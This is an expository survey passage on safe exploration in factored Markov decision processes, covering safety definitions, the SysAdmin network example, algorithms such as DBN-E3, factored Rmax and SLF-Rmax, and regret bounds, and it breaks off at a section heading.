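# Safe exploration in factored Markov decision processes: using variable structure to learn with fewer unsafe trials

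## What a factored environment is and what counts as an unsafe trial

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent starts without a description of its environment. It observes a situation, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, and over many trials it learns which actions lead to high reward. Safe exploration is the study of how to do this when some trials cause harm, such as a robot breaking itself or a car hitting something. Factored Markov decision processes are models in which a list of variables describes each situation and each variable depends on only a few others. Because one trial in such a model gives the agent information about many situations, the agent may learn with fewer trials, and perhaps with fewer harmful ones.

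Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning come from games and simulated robots, where a bad trial hurts nobody. Simão (2023) points out in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that agents can need millions of interactions to find a good policy, and that each interaction with a real system raises the probability of an accident. The usual objective is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, regardless of what happens along the way. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), safe reinforcement learning addresses this limitation by building safety constraints into the learning process.

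### Learning a model by trial

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its expected return from a starting state $s$ is

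$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, gives early rewards more weight than late ones. (Part of the literature uses episodes of fixed length instead and drops the discount.)

An agent that knows $P$ and $R$ can compute a good policy without trying any actions. If it does not know $P$, it can estimate it by counting outcomes. If it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ on $n(s,a)$ occasions, and $n(s,a,s')$ of them led to $s'$, its estimate is $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=n(s,a,s')/n(s,a)$. Once $n(s,a)$ reaches a threshold $m$, which depends on the accuracy and confidence the designer wants, the agent treats $(s,a)$ as a known pair, meaning it has enough data to predict the outcome.

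A flat learner does this separately for every state and action, as if the states were unrelated, which is slow when there are many of them. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, note that any algorithm that applies to all MDPs will, on some of them, need time at least proportional to the number of states times the number of actions before it can guarantee a near-optimal policy. To do better, the learner needs some information about the environment in advance.

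### States made of variables

The number of states doubles with every yes-or-no variable in the description. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (2000), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, saw the trouble in the reliance of standard planning algorithms on explicit lists of states. A factored MDP keeps the variables instead. A state is a list of values $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$, and for each action $a$ every variable $i$ has a set of parents $\mathrm{Pa}_a(i)$, the variables whose present values determine the distribution of its next value. The transition function is then a product of small distributions:

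$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\big(s'_i\mid s[\mathrm{Pa}_a(i)],\,a\big),$$

where $s[\mathrm{Pa}_a(i)]$ means the values of those parents in state $s$.

The formula assumes that, given the present state and the action, the next values of the variables are independent of one another and each depends only on its parents. A dynamic Bayesian network represents these assumptions as a diagram, with one column of nodes for the variables now, another for the variables one step later, and an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences. "Structure" refers to the arrows, not the probabilities attached to them.

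*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) gives an example with three heated rooms, where the first room shares a wall only with the second. To predict the first room's next temperature, the learner can pool all past data in which the first two rooms were at their current temperatures, regardless of the third room's temperature.

The standard test problem is a computer network. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2003) calls it SysAdmin. Each machine either works or has failed. At every step the administrator earns a reward for each working machine and may reboot one machine or do nothing. Any machine can fail on its own, and a failed neighbour makes this much more likely. The paper's small version has four machines in a one-way ring, so each machine's parents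 are itself and the machine before it. Guestrin's doctoral thesis, *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments* (2003), uses the same ring with different numbers. The chance that a machine works at the next step is as follows.

| Machine now | Machine before it | Guestrin and colleagues | Guestrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| working | failed | 0.475 | 0.5 |
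| failed | working | 0.0475 | 0.09 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 | 0.05 |
| agent reboots it | either | 1 | 1 |

The two columns have the same structure but different probabilities. A learner that "knows the structure" knows the rows of such a table but has to estimate the entries.

For example, suppose machine 1 has failed, the other three work, and the administrator does nothing. Using the first column of numbers, we can calculate the probability of any next state without a table of four-machine states. The chance that machines 1 and 2 are both down at the next step while 3 and 4 still work is the product $0.9525\times0.525\times0.95\times0.95$, or about 0.45.

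A variable's short list of parents limits what can influence it in one step, but not over many steps. Guestrin observes that over the long run all the variables usually become correlated. In the ring, for example, a failure passes from machine to machine until it has gone all the way round, so harm in one variable can eventually reach any other.

### What a learner has to estimate

Simão and Spaan's experiments use a larger instance with eight machines in a two-way ring. It has $2^8=256$ states and 9 actions (reboot one of the eight, or do nothing). A flat learner must learn about $256\times9=2{,}304$ state-action pairs, each with its own distribution over 256 possible next states.

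A factored learner estimates components, each of which is the next-value distribution of one variable for one setting of its parents. If a rebooted machine comes back up regardless of its neighbours, each machine needs only one component for the reboot case. Without a reboot, a machine's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, which adds $2^3=8$ components. The eight machines therefore have $8\times(8+1)=72$ components, and each is a single probability. The gap between the number of state-action pairs and the number of components widens quickly with size. A ring of 20 machines has about 22 million state-action pairs and 180 components.

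The figure of 72 also assumes the agent knows that a machine it leaves alone behaves the same way whichever other machine it reboots. Simão and Spaan's notation allows several actions to share a component like this. Simão's thesis instead lists components separately for each action, which raises the count for the same ring to $8\times(8\times8+1)=520$. The advantage over the flat learner's 2,304 then falls from a factor of 32 to a little over 4. So a good part of the saving in this example comes from sharing components across actions, in addition to the short lists of parents.

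Each trial also gives a factored learner eight observations, one for each machine, while a flat learner gets one observation of one state-action pair. In principle, nine well-chosen trials are enough to observe all 72 components once. In eight of them, the network starts in a different rotation of the cyclic pattern 00010111, where 0 is a failed machine, and the learner reboots the failed machine that sits between two failed neighbours. In the ninth, all eight machines are down and the learner does nothing. A real agent cannot set the network to any state it likes, and it needs many observations of each component, so nine is only a lower bound. Errors in the eight factors also add up in the product, so the learner has to know each component more precisely than it needs to know the whole. A pair becomes known only when all eight of its components are known.

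These savings are in data and do not make planning easy. Guestrin and colleagues warn that finding an exact solution can remain intractable even when the model is compact, and their own algorithms are approximate.

### Four meanings of "unsafe"

An unsafe trial is an action, taken while learning, that breaks the safety condition that applies. The literature uses at least four conditions, and some actions are unsafe under only some of them. For example, an agent in the eight-machine ring might leave a failed machine down for twenty steps to measure how quickly its neighbours fail.

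Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. This probability is averaged over the agent's beliefs about its environment, and the same return policy must be used for all of those beliefs. They define safety for policies rather than states because two policies can take the same action from the same starting state and still differ in safety. In their example, one such policy is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. A list of forbidden states is also insufficient because, as *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) explains, an agent that only enters safe states can get stuck in one that no safe action leads out of.

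This condition rules out only irreversible harm. In SysAdmin it rules out nothing, because a reboot always restores a machine, so the network can leave any combination of working and failed machines. The twenty-step experiment therefore satisfies the condition, as would leaving the whole network down for a year, provided someone could still reboot it.

**Staying under a cost limit.** The designer adds a cost signal, separate from the reward, and a ceiling on its expected sum over an episode, which makes the model a constrained MDP. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) counts a policy as unsafe when its expected cost exceeds the ceiling. SysAdmin has no cost signal, so whether the twenty-step experiment is safe depends on the one the designer adds. A cost for every failed machine at every step could well make the experiment unsafe.

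Because the condition limits only expected cost, individual episodes can exceed the ceiling. Suppose the agent reaches a hazardous choice in half of all episodes, the bad option costs 1, and the ceiling is 0.1. A policy that takes the bad option in one of every five such episodes has an expected cost of exactly 0.1, so it complies, even though one episode in ten costs ten times the ceiling. The condition also does not cover harms to which the designer assigned no cost.

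**Doing no worse than the baseline policy.** In many applications a policy is already running, perhaps one an engineer wrote by hand, and there are logs of what it did. The learner proposes a replacement. Simão and Spaan call the learner safe if, with high probability, the replacement's expected return is at most a small margin below the baseline's in every transition model that fits the logs at the chosen confidence level (the uncertainty set). An algorithm that always proposes the baseline is safe by this definition.

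The standard is therefore relative, so if the baseline does damage, the replacement may do as much. It is also defined by reward, so it misses any harm the reward function leaves out. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the term "negative side effects" for immediate, undesired effects that the model leaves out, and even an optimal policy can produce them when the reward is incomplete. In the ring, a replacement that permanently abandoned one machine but kept the other seven running better than before would meet the standard, since the reward only counts working machines. A learner that works from logs makes no trials, so it would never run the twenty-step experiment.

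In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) define a safe policy as one that changes only the variables the user has permitted it to change. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot sorts the variables into free, locked and unknown ones, and treats the unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise. A safe policy never visits a state in which a locked or unknown variable differs from its initial value. In this basic form, even opening a door without permission and closing it again is a violation. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the agent has no policy it knows to be safe. The agent must then ask about as few side effects as possible until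 it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

The condition does not cover harm through permitted variables or harm to anything that no variable describes. For example, the robot's own position is free, so the condition would not keep it off a staircase. The 2018 work also assumes that the agent knows the complete model and is unsure only about the user's wishes, so it involves no learning by trial. The condition fits SysAdmin badly because machines there fail by chance. If one machine is locked as "working", the only policy sure to comply reboots that machine at every step, and if two are locked, no policy is sure to comply. With one machine locked, the twenty-step experiment is still allowed if the failed machine is a free one and the agent spends all twenty steps rebooting the locked one.

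### Fewer samples and fewer unsafe trials

Researchers usually measure how efficiently an agent learns by its sample complexity, which Simão and Spaan define as the expected number of non-optimal actions the agent takes before it starts acting optimally. A non-optimal action need not be unsafe. For example, rebooting a healthy machine while another is down usually wastes a step but breaks nothing.

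If a learner makes $N$ trials and a fraction $u$ of them are unsafe, the harm during learning is $N\times u$ unsafe trials. Factored learning reduces $N$, but it reduces harm only if $u$ doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain. For example, 10,000 trials with 1% unsafe and 1,000 trials with 10% unsafe both do the same harm, 100 unsafe trials. The fraction $u$ may rise because many efficient learners explore by optimism, which means they act as if whatever is still uncertain were favourable and so head for the states and actions they know least about. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated exploration of Martian terrain, a rover that explored in a similar way without a safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater, while the constrained rover covered more ground, so ignoring safety also hurt learning in that case.

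Simão and colleagues therefore measure reward lost relative to the best safe policy separately from cost above the ceiling. An episode that stays below the ceiling does not offset the excess cost of another. The number of samples relates to safety differently when learning from logged data. Needing fewer samples lets the operator replace the baseline sooner, but any harm done while collecting the logs has already happened.

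The ring shows when a saving in samples does carry over. Suppose the operator counts as unsafe any action that the agent takes while four or more of the eight machines are down. Of the 256 states, 163 are of this kind. A flat learner that wants every pair to be known must therefore make unsafe trials at 1,467 of its 2,304 pairs, $m$ times each. A factored learner need not choose any. Each component involves at most three machines, so it can observe all 72 with no more than three down, and then use the product formula to predict what would happen with four, six or eight down. (Chance failures may still take the network there, whatever the agent intends.)

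Under a stricter rule that counts three failed machines as unsafe, each machine has one component, "this machine and both its neighbours have failed", that occurs in no safe state. The learner therefore needs unsafe trials to learn eight of the 72 components, however efficiently it learns the rest.

Even the favourable case depends on the structure being right. If the machines shared a power supply that tripped when four were down, the three-machine components would still fit all the safe data perfectly. The learner's predictions would be wrong only in the states it had avoided because they were dangerous.

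## Learning when the dependencies are given in advance (from 1999)

The earliest learning algorithms for factored MDPs were given the structure and estimated only the probabilities. They have no safety condition, but later safe methods reuse their way of counting. The way these early algorithms explore also shows how a learner can need few trials and still seek out the harmful ones. *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) later showed how to learn the structure too.

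### DBN-E3

Kearns and Koller's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (1999) adapted a flat learner, E3 ("Explicit Exploit or Explore"), into DBN-E3, named after dynamic Bayesian networks. E3 needs a number of trials polynomial in the number of states, so it is little use when there are many variables. DBN-E3 keeps its counts in the small tables instead. After each step it updates one table entry per variable, recording which value the variable took, given the action and the values of its parents.

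An entry becomes known when its count is high enough that the estimated probability is within $\alpha$ of the true one, except with a small probability $\delta$. This takes a count of order $\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\log\frac1\delta$. Kearns and Koller set $\alpha$ to the order of $\big(\varepsilon/(T^2 n v R_{\max})\big)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in average return, $T$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, $n$ is the number of variables, $v$ is the largest number of values any variable can take, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward. The required count is therefore polynomial, but it grows with the fourth power of $n$ and the eighth power of $T$, so doubling $T$ multiplies it by 256.

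A component is known when all its entries are. While the agent is in a state where some component is still unknown, it "wanders": it takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Once it reaches a state whose components are all known, it has nothing to learn on the spot and has to decide where to go. For this it builds a model out of the known components alone. In the model, a variable whose next value depends on an unknown component takes on an extra, made-up value and keeps it for ever. (Flat E3 sends all unknown states to a single sink state. Kearns and Koller needed a sink made of variables, so that a planner for factored MDPs could still use the model.)

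The agent then plans twice with this model. In the exploitation plan, the total reward is zero or negative from the moment any variable takes the made-up value, so the agent stays with what it knows. In the exploration plan, only the made-up value earns a reward. The agent follows the exploitation plan if its return is close to optimal, and otherwise explores for up to $T$ steps. A lemma guarantees that either some policy earns nearly the optimal return within the known part, or some policy has at least a certain minimum chance of using an unknown component within $T$ steps. Each such use raises a count that was too low, and there are only as many counts as table entries, so the exploration eventually ends.

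The exploitation plan is cautious, but the exploration plan is unsafe because it leaves out penalties the agent has already learned about. It sets all real rewards to zero, so a route through a penalized state counts as being as good as any other. Wandering is also unsafe, since it keeps trying every action in turn, however badly that action has turned out before.

Kearns and Koller prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, DBN-E3 comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal average return after a number of actions polynomial in the number of table entries, $T$, $R_{\max}$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. For discounted rewards, the algorithm instead halts in some state and outputs a policy that is near-optimal *from that state*. If the agent has caused irreversible damage by then, the policy is only guaranteed to be close to the best that is still possible.

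### Factored Rmax

Rmax, another flat learner, needs only one plan. The agent assumes that every unknown pair leads to the highest possible reward forever and plans with that model. It then either collects a high return or learns something new. Factored Rmax does the same with components. In Simão and Spaan's description, the agent keeps two kinds of counter: $n(j)$, the number of times it has observed component $j$, and $n(x_i,j)$, how many of those times variable $i$ took the value $x_i$. The algorithm runs as follows.

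1. Estimate each component as $\hat P(x_i\mid j)=n(x_i,j)/n(j)$.
2. Call a pair $(s,a)$ known if each of its $n$ components has at least $m$ observations. (The threshold may differ from variable to variable.)
3. For known pairs, predict the next state with the product of the estimated components. Give every other pair the value $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is what the highest reward at every step from now on would be worth.
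4. Plan with this model, take the action the plan recommends, and update one component counter for each variable.
5. When a counter reaches $m$, plan again.

Each visit to an unknown pair adds an observation to at least one component that has fewer than $m$. With $Q$ components, the agent can therefore make at most $Q\times m$ such visits. In the eight-machine ring, that is $72m$ visits, against $2{,}304m$ for flat Rmax (the two thresholds are not equal, as we will see). When the agent is not visiting an unknown pair and its current plan is unlikely to reach one soon, the model is accurate for the pairs it is likely to visit, so it is acting nearly optimally. Otherwise, it will probably use up some of the $Q\times m$ visits.

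According to Alexander Strehl's 2007 paper *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, factored Rmax acts near-optimally except on a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the compact representation. Strehl extended the result to factored IE, an algorithm that explores by interval estimation, and expected it to do better than factored Rmax on most problems.

A bound that is polynomial in the number of components is useful only when there are few components. For each action, a yes-or-no variable with 3 yes-or-no parents has 8 components, and one with 20 such parents has about a million.

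The guarantee limits how many steps are far from optimal, but any of those steps may be harmful. Simão and Spaan later used the test in step 2 more safely, to decide where a new policy may depart from the baseline.

### Why the errors add

All of this depends on the product of the estimates being accurate whenever each estimate is accurate. Accuracy is usually measured by the L1 distance between two distributions, the sum over all outcomes of the absolute difference between their probabilities. Simão and Spaan quote the lemma from Strehl's 2007 paper: if each of the $n$ estimated components is within $\varepsilon/n$ of the true one, the estimated transition distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution.

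Osband and Van Roy give a short proof. Take two variables with true distributions $p$ and $q$ and estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat q$. For any pair of outcomes,

$$|p_iq_j-\hat p_i\hat q_j|\;\le\; q_j\,|p_i-\hat p_i|+\hat p_i\,|q_j-\hat q_j| .$$

The right-hand side replaces one factor at a time, first $p_i$ by $\hat p_i$ and then $q_j$ by $\hat q_j$. Now sum over all $i$ and $j$. The $q_j$ in the first term add up to 1, and so do the $\hat p_i$ in the second, which leaves

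$$\|pq-\hat p\hat q\|_1\;\le\;\|p-\hat p\|_1+\|q-\hat q\|_1 .$$

Adding the remaining variables one by one gives a bound equal to the sum of all $n$ errors. Suppose two machines each keep working with probability 0.95 and the agent estimates 0.93 for both. Each estimate is off by 0.04 in L1 distance (0.02 for "working" and 0.02 for "failed"). The joint distribution over the four outcomes is off by 0.0752, slightly less than the bound of 0.08.

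Errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing the target error from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/n$ requires $n^2$ times as many observations of each component. This increase is substantial, but much smaller than the fourth power in Kearns and Koller's analysis. A flat learner instead has to estimate a distribution over all $2^n$ next states. Osband and Van Roy use a standard bound in which the chance of an L1 error of $\varepsilon$ or more after $N$ observations is at most $\exp(k\ln 2-N\varepsilon^2/2)$, where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes. For a flat learner $k$ is the number of states, and for a component it is the number of values of one variable.

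### An illustration: one harmful combination among ten variables

As an invented example, suppose a state consists of ten binary variables, $X_1$ to $X_{10}$, and action $a$ causes harm exactly when $X_1=X_2=1$. The agent can see afterwards whether harm occurred.

Of the 1,024 states, 256 have $X_1=X_2=1$. A flat learner that needs $m$ visits to every state-action pair may therefore cause harm $256m$ times. A factored learner that knows that harm depends only on $X_1$ and $X_2$ needs to observe just their four settings, one of which is harmful, so it may cause harm $m$ times.

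The learner also has to learn what $a$ does to the ten variables. Suppose the variables form a ring, and the parents of each are itself and the one before it. Four starting states then cover every combination of parent values if, in each state, the odd-numbered variables share one value and the even-numbered variables share one value, and the four states go through the four combinations of these two values. One of the four states has $X_1=X_2=1$, so the learner needs $4m$ trials of $a$, of which $m$ do harm. The flat learner needs $1{,}024m$, of which $256m$ do harm. The number of trials $N$ in the earlier formula has fallen by a factor of 256, while the unsafe fraction $u$ is still one quarter.

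Is it fair to use the same $m$ for both learners? With a second action, there are 2,048 pairs for the flat learner and 80 components for the factored one. For an L1 error of 0.1 and 95% confidence over the whole table, Osband and Van Roy's bound gives about 144,000 visits per pair and 175,000 observations per component. So the factored learner's threshold is somewhat higher, and the saving is a factor of about 210 instead of 256. (These are worst-case figures, and a designer with any sense would try something smaller.)

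The learner still needs some harmful trials because it treats the four settings of $X_1$ and $X_2$ as unrelated. However often it tries $a$ with one or both of them at 0, it learns nothing about what happens when both are 1. Within a single variable's table, a factored learner generalizes no better than a flat one. If the learner knew that harm was deterministic, one harmful trial would be enough, and it could avoid that one only with information from a source other than its own trials. If some variable had $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ as parents, learning that variable would take at least $2m$ harmful trials, $m$ for each value of $X_3$.

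### Why optimism leads the agent to the harmful case

The figure of $m$ also assumes well-chosen trials. Factored Rmax chooses them by optimism. Suppose the agent has learned what $a$ does in the three harmless settings and has happened to avoid the fourth. The pairs with $X_1=X_2=1$ are now the only ones for action $a$ that still carry the fictitious reward, so they look like the best way to use $a$.

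The agent can be strongly drawn to an unknown pair. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a highest reward of 1, an unknown pair is worth 20. A policy that earns a steady 0.5 per step is worth 10, so an agent following it would give up all reward for up to 13 steps to reach the unknown pair. One bad outcome there does not deter the agent, because the pair keeps its fictitious value until the counters reach $m$, whatever the agent has seen.

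The rule for known pairs can cause more harmful trials. A pair is unknown if *any* of its components is unknown, and the fictitious value then replaces everything the agent has learned about that pair. So even after $m$ harmful trials have taught the agent that $a$ does harm at $X_1=X_2=1$, it may take $a$ there again to find out how $a$ affects $X_7$. In the ring of ten variables, 33 components can occur together with $X_1=X_2=1$ under action $a$, so exploration could cause up to $33m$ harmful trials. This bound is loose because each trial adds to ten counters at once, but factored Rmax can still exceed the $m$ harmful trials that a careful experimenter would need.

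Optimism is a sensible rule if the worst that can happen is a wasted step, but not if people have kept the system out of dangerous states. Those states then have the least data, so an optimistic learner will tend to try them.

### The planner these algorithms assume

Kearns and Koller assume that the agent can call a planner that finds a near-optimal policy for any factored MDP, and they count each call as one step of computation. Such a component, which an analysis uses without explaining how to build it, is called an oracle. In *Algorithm-Directed Exploration for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Patrascu and Schuurmans (2002) objected that nobody could feasibly implement this oracle, and they replaced it with a practical approximate planner based on linear programming.

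Planning remains difficult. Szita and Lőrincz (2009), in *Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs*, built their learner on a planner that runs in polynomial time and always converges, but the error of its solution depends on how well the functions chosen by the designer can approximate the value of a state. Deng, Devic and Juba (2022), in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions*, point out that planning for one factored MDP is already hard, and that optimistic methods may instead have to find the best policy for the most favourable model in a whole family.

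Deng and colleagues avoid the oracle by assuming that the optimal value function is a weighted sum of known functions, each depending on only a few variables. This lets them drop the assumption that variables change independently. In one example, an agent on a grid pays a penalty for bumping into randomly moving objects. An object in one cell is not in another, so the contents of the cells are correlated, and an ordinary factored MDP with one variable per cell cannot represent this correlation. If a policy without collisions exists, the optimal value is zero everywhere, so the weighted-sum assumption holds with all weights equal to zero. The method is still optimistic, so the agent may collide while it learns. Deng and colleagues also note that their optimistic planning problem is easier to formulate and solve than an earlier pessimistic one.

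### Regret bounds

From 2014 on, most analyses measured regret. In a problem that comes in episodes, this is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}(s_k)-V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the state in which episode $k$ starts, $V^*$ is the expected return of an optimal policy and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent follows in that episode. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, the average loss per step goes to zero.

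Osband and Van Roy gave the first near-optimal bounds of this kind for factored MDPs. They analysed two algorithms, both of which are given the structure. UCRL-Factored keeps a confidence set for each component and follows the best policy for the most favourable model those sets allow. PSRL instead draws one model at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for that model. Its bound holds on average over the prior, whereas UCRL-Factored's holds with high probability in any one environment.

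Tian, Qian and Sra (2020), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, tightened the bounds with two algorithms that add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried state-action pairs. The simpler one, F-UCBVI, adds $H\sqrt{L/(2N_i)}$ for each variable, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $N_i$ is the number of observations of the relevant component and $L$ is a logarithmic factor. They found that these bonuses alone do not guarantee optimism, because errors in different variables interact, so they added a term for each pair of variables. This term is large at first but shrinks quickly. Their second algorithm, F-EULER, uses estimates of variance to make the bonus smaller.

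Talebi, Jonsson and Maillard (2021), in *Improved Exploration in Factored Average-Reward MDPs*, study an agent that is never reset. Their bound for DBN-UCRL replaces the diameter $D$ (the expected number of steps to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states) with a local version for each variable. In one of their examples, where two agents move independently along chains of $k$ states, the diameter grows with $k^2$ while the local version stays below a constant.

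In the table, $X_i$ is the number of settings of the parents and action for variable $i$, and $v_i$ is the number of values the variable can take. For DBN-UCRL, $D_{i,x}$ is the local diameter at setting $x$, and $v_{i,x}$ is the number of values the variable can move to from that setting. All four bounds leave out logarithmic factors and the terms for learning the rewards.

| Algorithm | Source | Leading term of the bound |
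|---|---|---|
| UCRL-Factored | Osband and Van Roy | $D\sum_i\sqrt{v_iX_iT}$ |
| F-UCBVI | Tian and colleagues | $\sum_i\sqrt{H^2X_iT}$ |
| F-EULER | Tian and colleagues | $\sum_i\sqrt{HX_iT}$ |
| DBN-UCRL | Talebi and colleagues | $\sum_i\sqrt{\sum_x D_{i,x}^2\,v_{i,x}T}$ |

Tian and colleagues also prove that, if every variable depends on itself and on some part of the action, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\max_i\sqrt{HX_iT}$. F-EULER is therefore optimal for these structures up to logarithmic factors. The best possible bound for arbitrary structures is an open problem.

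On small problems, the bound for a factored learner can be worse than the bound for a flat one. Talebi and colleagues ran experiments on SysAdmin with seven servers, each depending on itself and at most one other, which gives $128\times8=1{,}024$ state-action pairs. The best bound for a flat learner grows with $\sqrt{1024}=32$, while the bound for a factored learner grows with $7\times\sqrt{2\times2\times8}$, or about 40. With 20 servers, the same calculation gives about 4,690 for the flat learner and 183 for the factored one.

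In the experiments, the factored learner did much better than this comparison suggests. DBN-UCRL had clearly lower regret than a flat algorithm with the same kind of confidence sets, and lower regret than UCRL-Factored, whether the servers were arranged in a circle or a tree. A version of PSRL did better still, but Talebi and colleagues had given it the reward function, and its results varied a great deal between runs in two of the other test problems. The experiments measured only regret, so we don't know how many servers each algorithm let fail in order to learn.

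### What regret leaves out

Regret is the total reward lost. A learner that loses 0.01 in each of 1,000 episodes and a learner that loses 10 in a single episode both have a regret of 10, even though the first made only small mistakes and the second may have caused serious damage. Neither regret nor the comparison with a baseline policy accounts for harm that the reward function leaves out.

The designer can limit harm to some extent by putting a large penalty on it. If every harmful action lowers the expected return by at least $\Delta$ compared with acting optimally, the expected number of harmful actions is at most the expected regret divided by $\Delta$. But the theorems assume rewards within a fixed range, so $\Delta$ cannot be arbitrarily large, and the resulting bound on harmful actions still grows with $\sqrt T$.

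The limit is also very weak early on. With ten yes-or-no variables, three parents each (counting the action as one), ten-step episodes and 95% confidence, Osband and Van Roy's simplified bound for UCRL-Factored is higher than the regret of an agent that earns nothing for about the first 12 million steps. F-UCBVI's bonuses also start out large. With ten variables, two actions, ten-step episodes and a million steps in all, the bonus for a single component stays above half the highest possible return until the agent has observed that component 73 times.

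The bounds also do not account for irreversible harm. A diameter is finite only if the agent can get from any state to any other, so the bound for UCRL-Factored becomes infinite in an environment with a trap. In episodic problems, the reset rules out lasting harm because the agent starts afresh however the last episode ended. Strehl's theorem counts non-optimal steps, which can also miss irreversible harm. A robot at the bottom of a staircase with no way back up may be acting optimally for its position, in which case the count stops rising.

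Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, makes a related complaint, that regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable. A clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. Steier recommends PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, under which the learner outputs a policy that is, with high probability, within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after a stated number of episodes. This helps in deciding when to deploy a policy, but it does not protect patients in the trial, because the guarantee places no limit on harm during learning. Limiting that harm requires a separate safety condition, such as the cost ceiling that Chen and colleagues brought into regret analysis for factored MDPs in 2021.

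The agent does not need optimism when it only has left to learn about variables that its actions do not affect, such as the weather or a market price. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) gives a regret bound for this case. Over $K$ episodes of length $H$, the leading term is $H\sqrt{S^{\bullet}K}$, where $S^{\bullet}$ is the number of states of the part that the agent cannot influence. This term does not depend on the number of actions. The algorithm adds no bonus for unfamiliar pairs and follows the best policy for its current estimates. The agent learns just as much about the weather whichever action it takes, so it never has to try a dangerous one to learn, although it may still choose one because its forecast is wrong.

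## Learning the dependencies themselves, and what this assumes (from 2006)

An engineer can often list the variables of a system without knowing which of them influence which. They could still run factored Rmax by assuming that every variable depends on all the others. But Chakraborty and Stone (2011) point out in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs* that the data needed then grows exponentially with the number of variables, which the factored model was meant to avoid.

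In 2006 Diuk, Littman and Strehl announced a method that finds each variable's parents while the agent learns to act, in *Efficient exploration and learning of structure in factored-state MDPs*. Strehl, Diuk and Littman published it a year later as SLF-Rmax, which learns in one long trial without resets. Other structure learners of the time had worked well in particular domains, but SLF-Rmax was, to Chakraborty and Stone's knowledge, the first with a formal guarantee on the number of samples.

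SLF-Rmax and the three algorithms that followed it explore optimistically and have no safety condition. The agent now has to learn which variables matter as well as how much they matter. This takes extra trials, and some of them are harmful.

### SLF-Rmax

The designer gives the learner an in-degree bound $d$. For each variable and action, the candidates are all sets of $d$ variables, of which there are $k=\binom{n}{d}$. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and wants to predict the next value of variable $i$. It accepts a candidate $Z$ if adding any other candidate $Z'$ leaves the prediction almost unchanged:

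$$\hat P(s'_i\mid s[Z\cup Z'],a)\;\approx\;\hat P(s'_i\mid s[Z],a)\quad\text{for every } Z'.$$

The comparison counts only if the agent has seen the combined setting $s[Z\cup Z']$ at least $m$ times. If some candidate passes, the learner predicts with it. Otherwise the learner outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"), and factored Rmax gives the pair its usual optimistic value.

Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, explain why the rule works. Given enough data, the true parents pass because no other variable makes a difference once their values are fixed. A wrong set may also pass, but only after being compared with the true parents. Its estimate and theirs are then both close to the estimate for the two sets combined, and so to each other. The learner can therefore predict accurately without identifying the parents.

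Comparing every candidate with every other is expensive. According to Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, discovering the structure takes

$$O\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

samples. With ten variables and $d=2$ there are 45 candidates, and $k^2$ is 2,025.

Strehl and colleagues introduced a simulated stock market as a test problem. Diuk and colleagues reran it with three sectors of two stocks each, using the original parameters ($m=20$ for SLF-Rmax, $m=10$ for factored Rmax). SLF-Rmax reached a near-optimal policy, but later than factored Rmax, which was given the structure as input.

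### The harmful combination again

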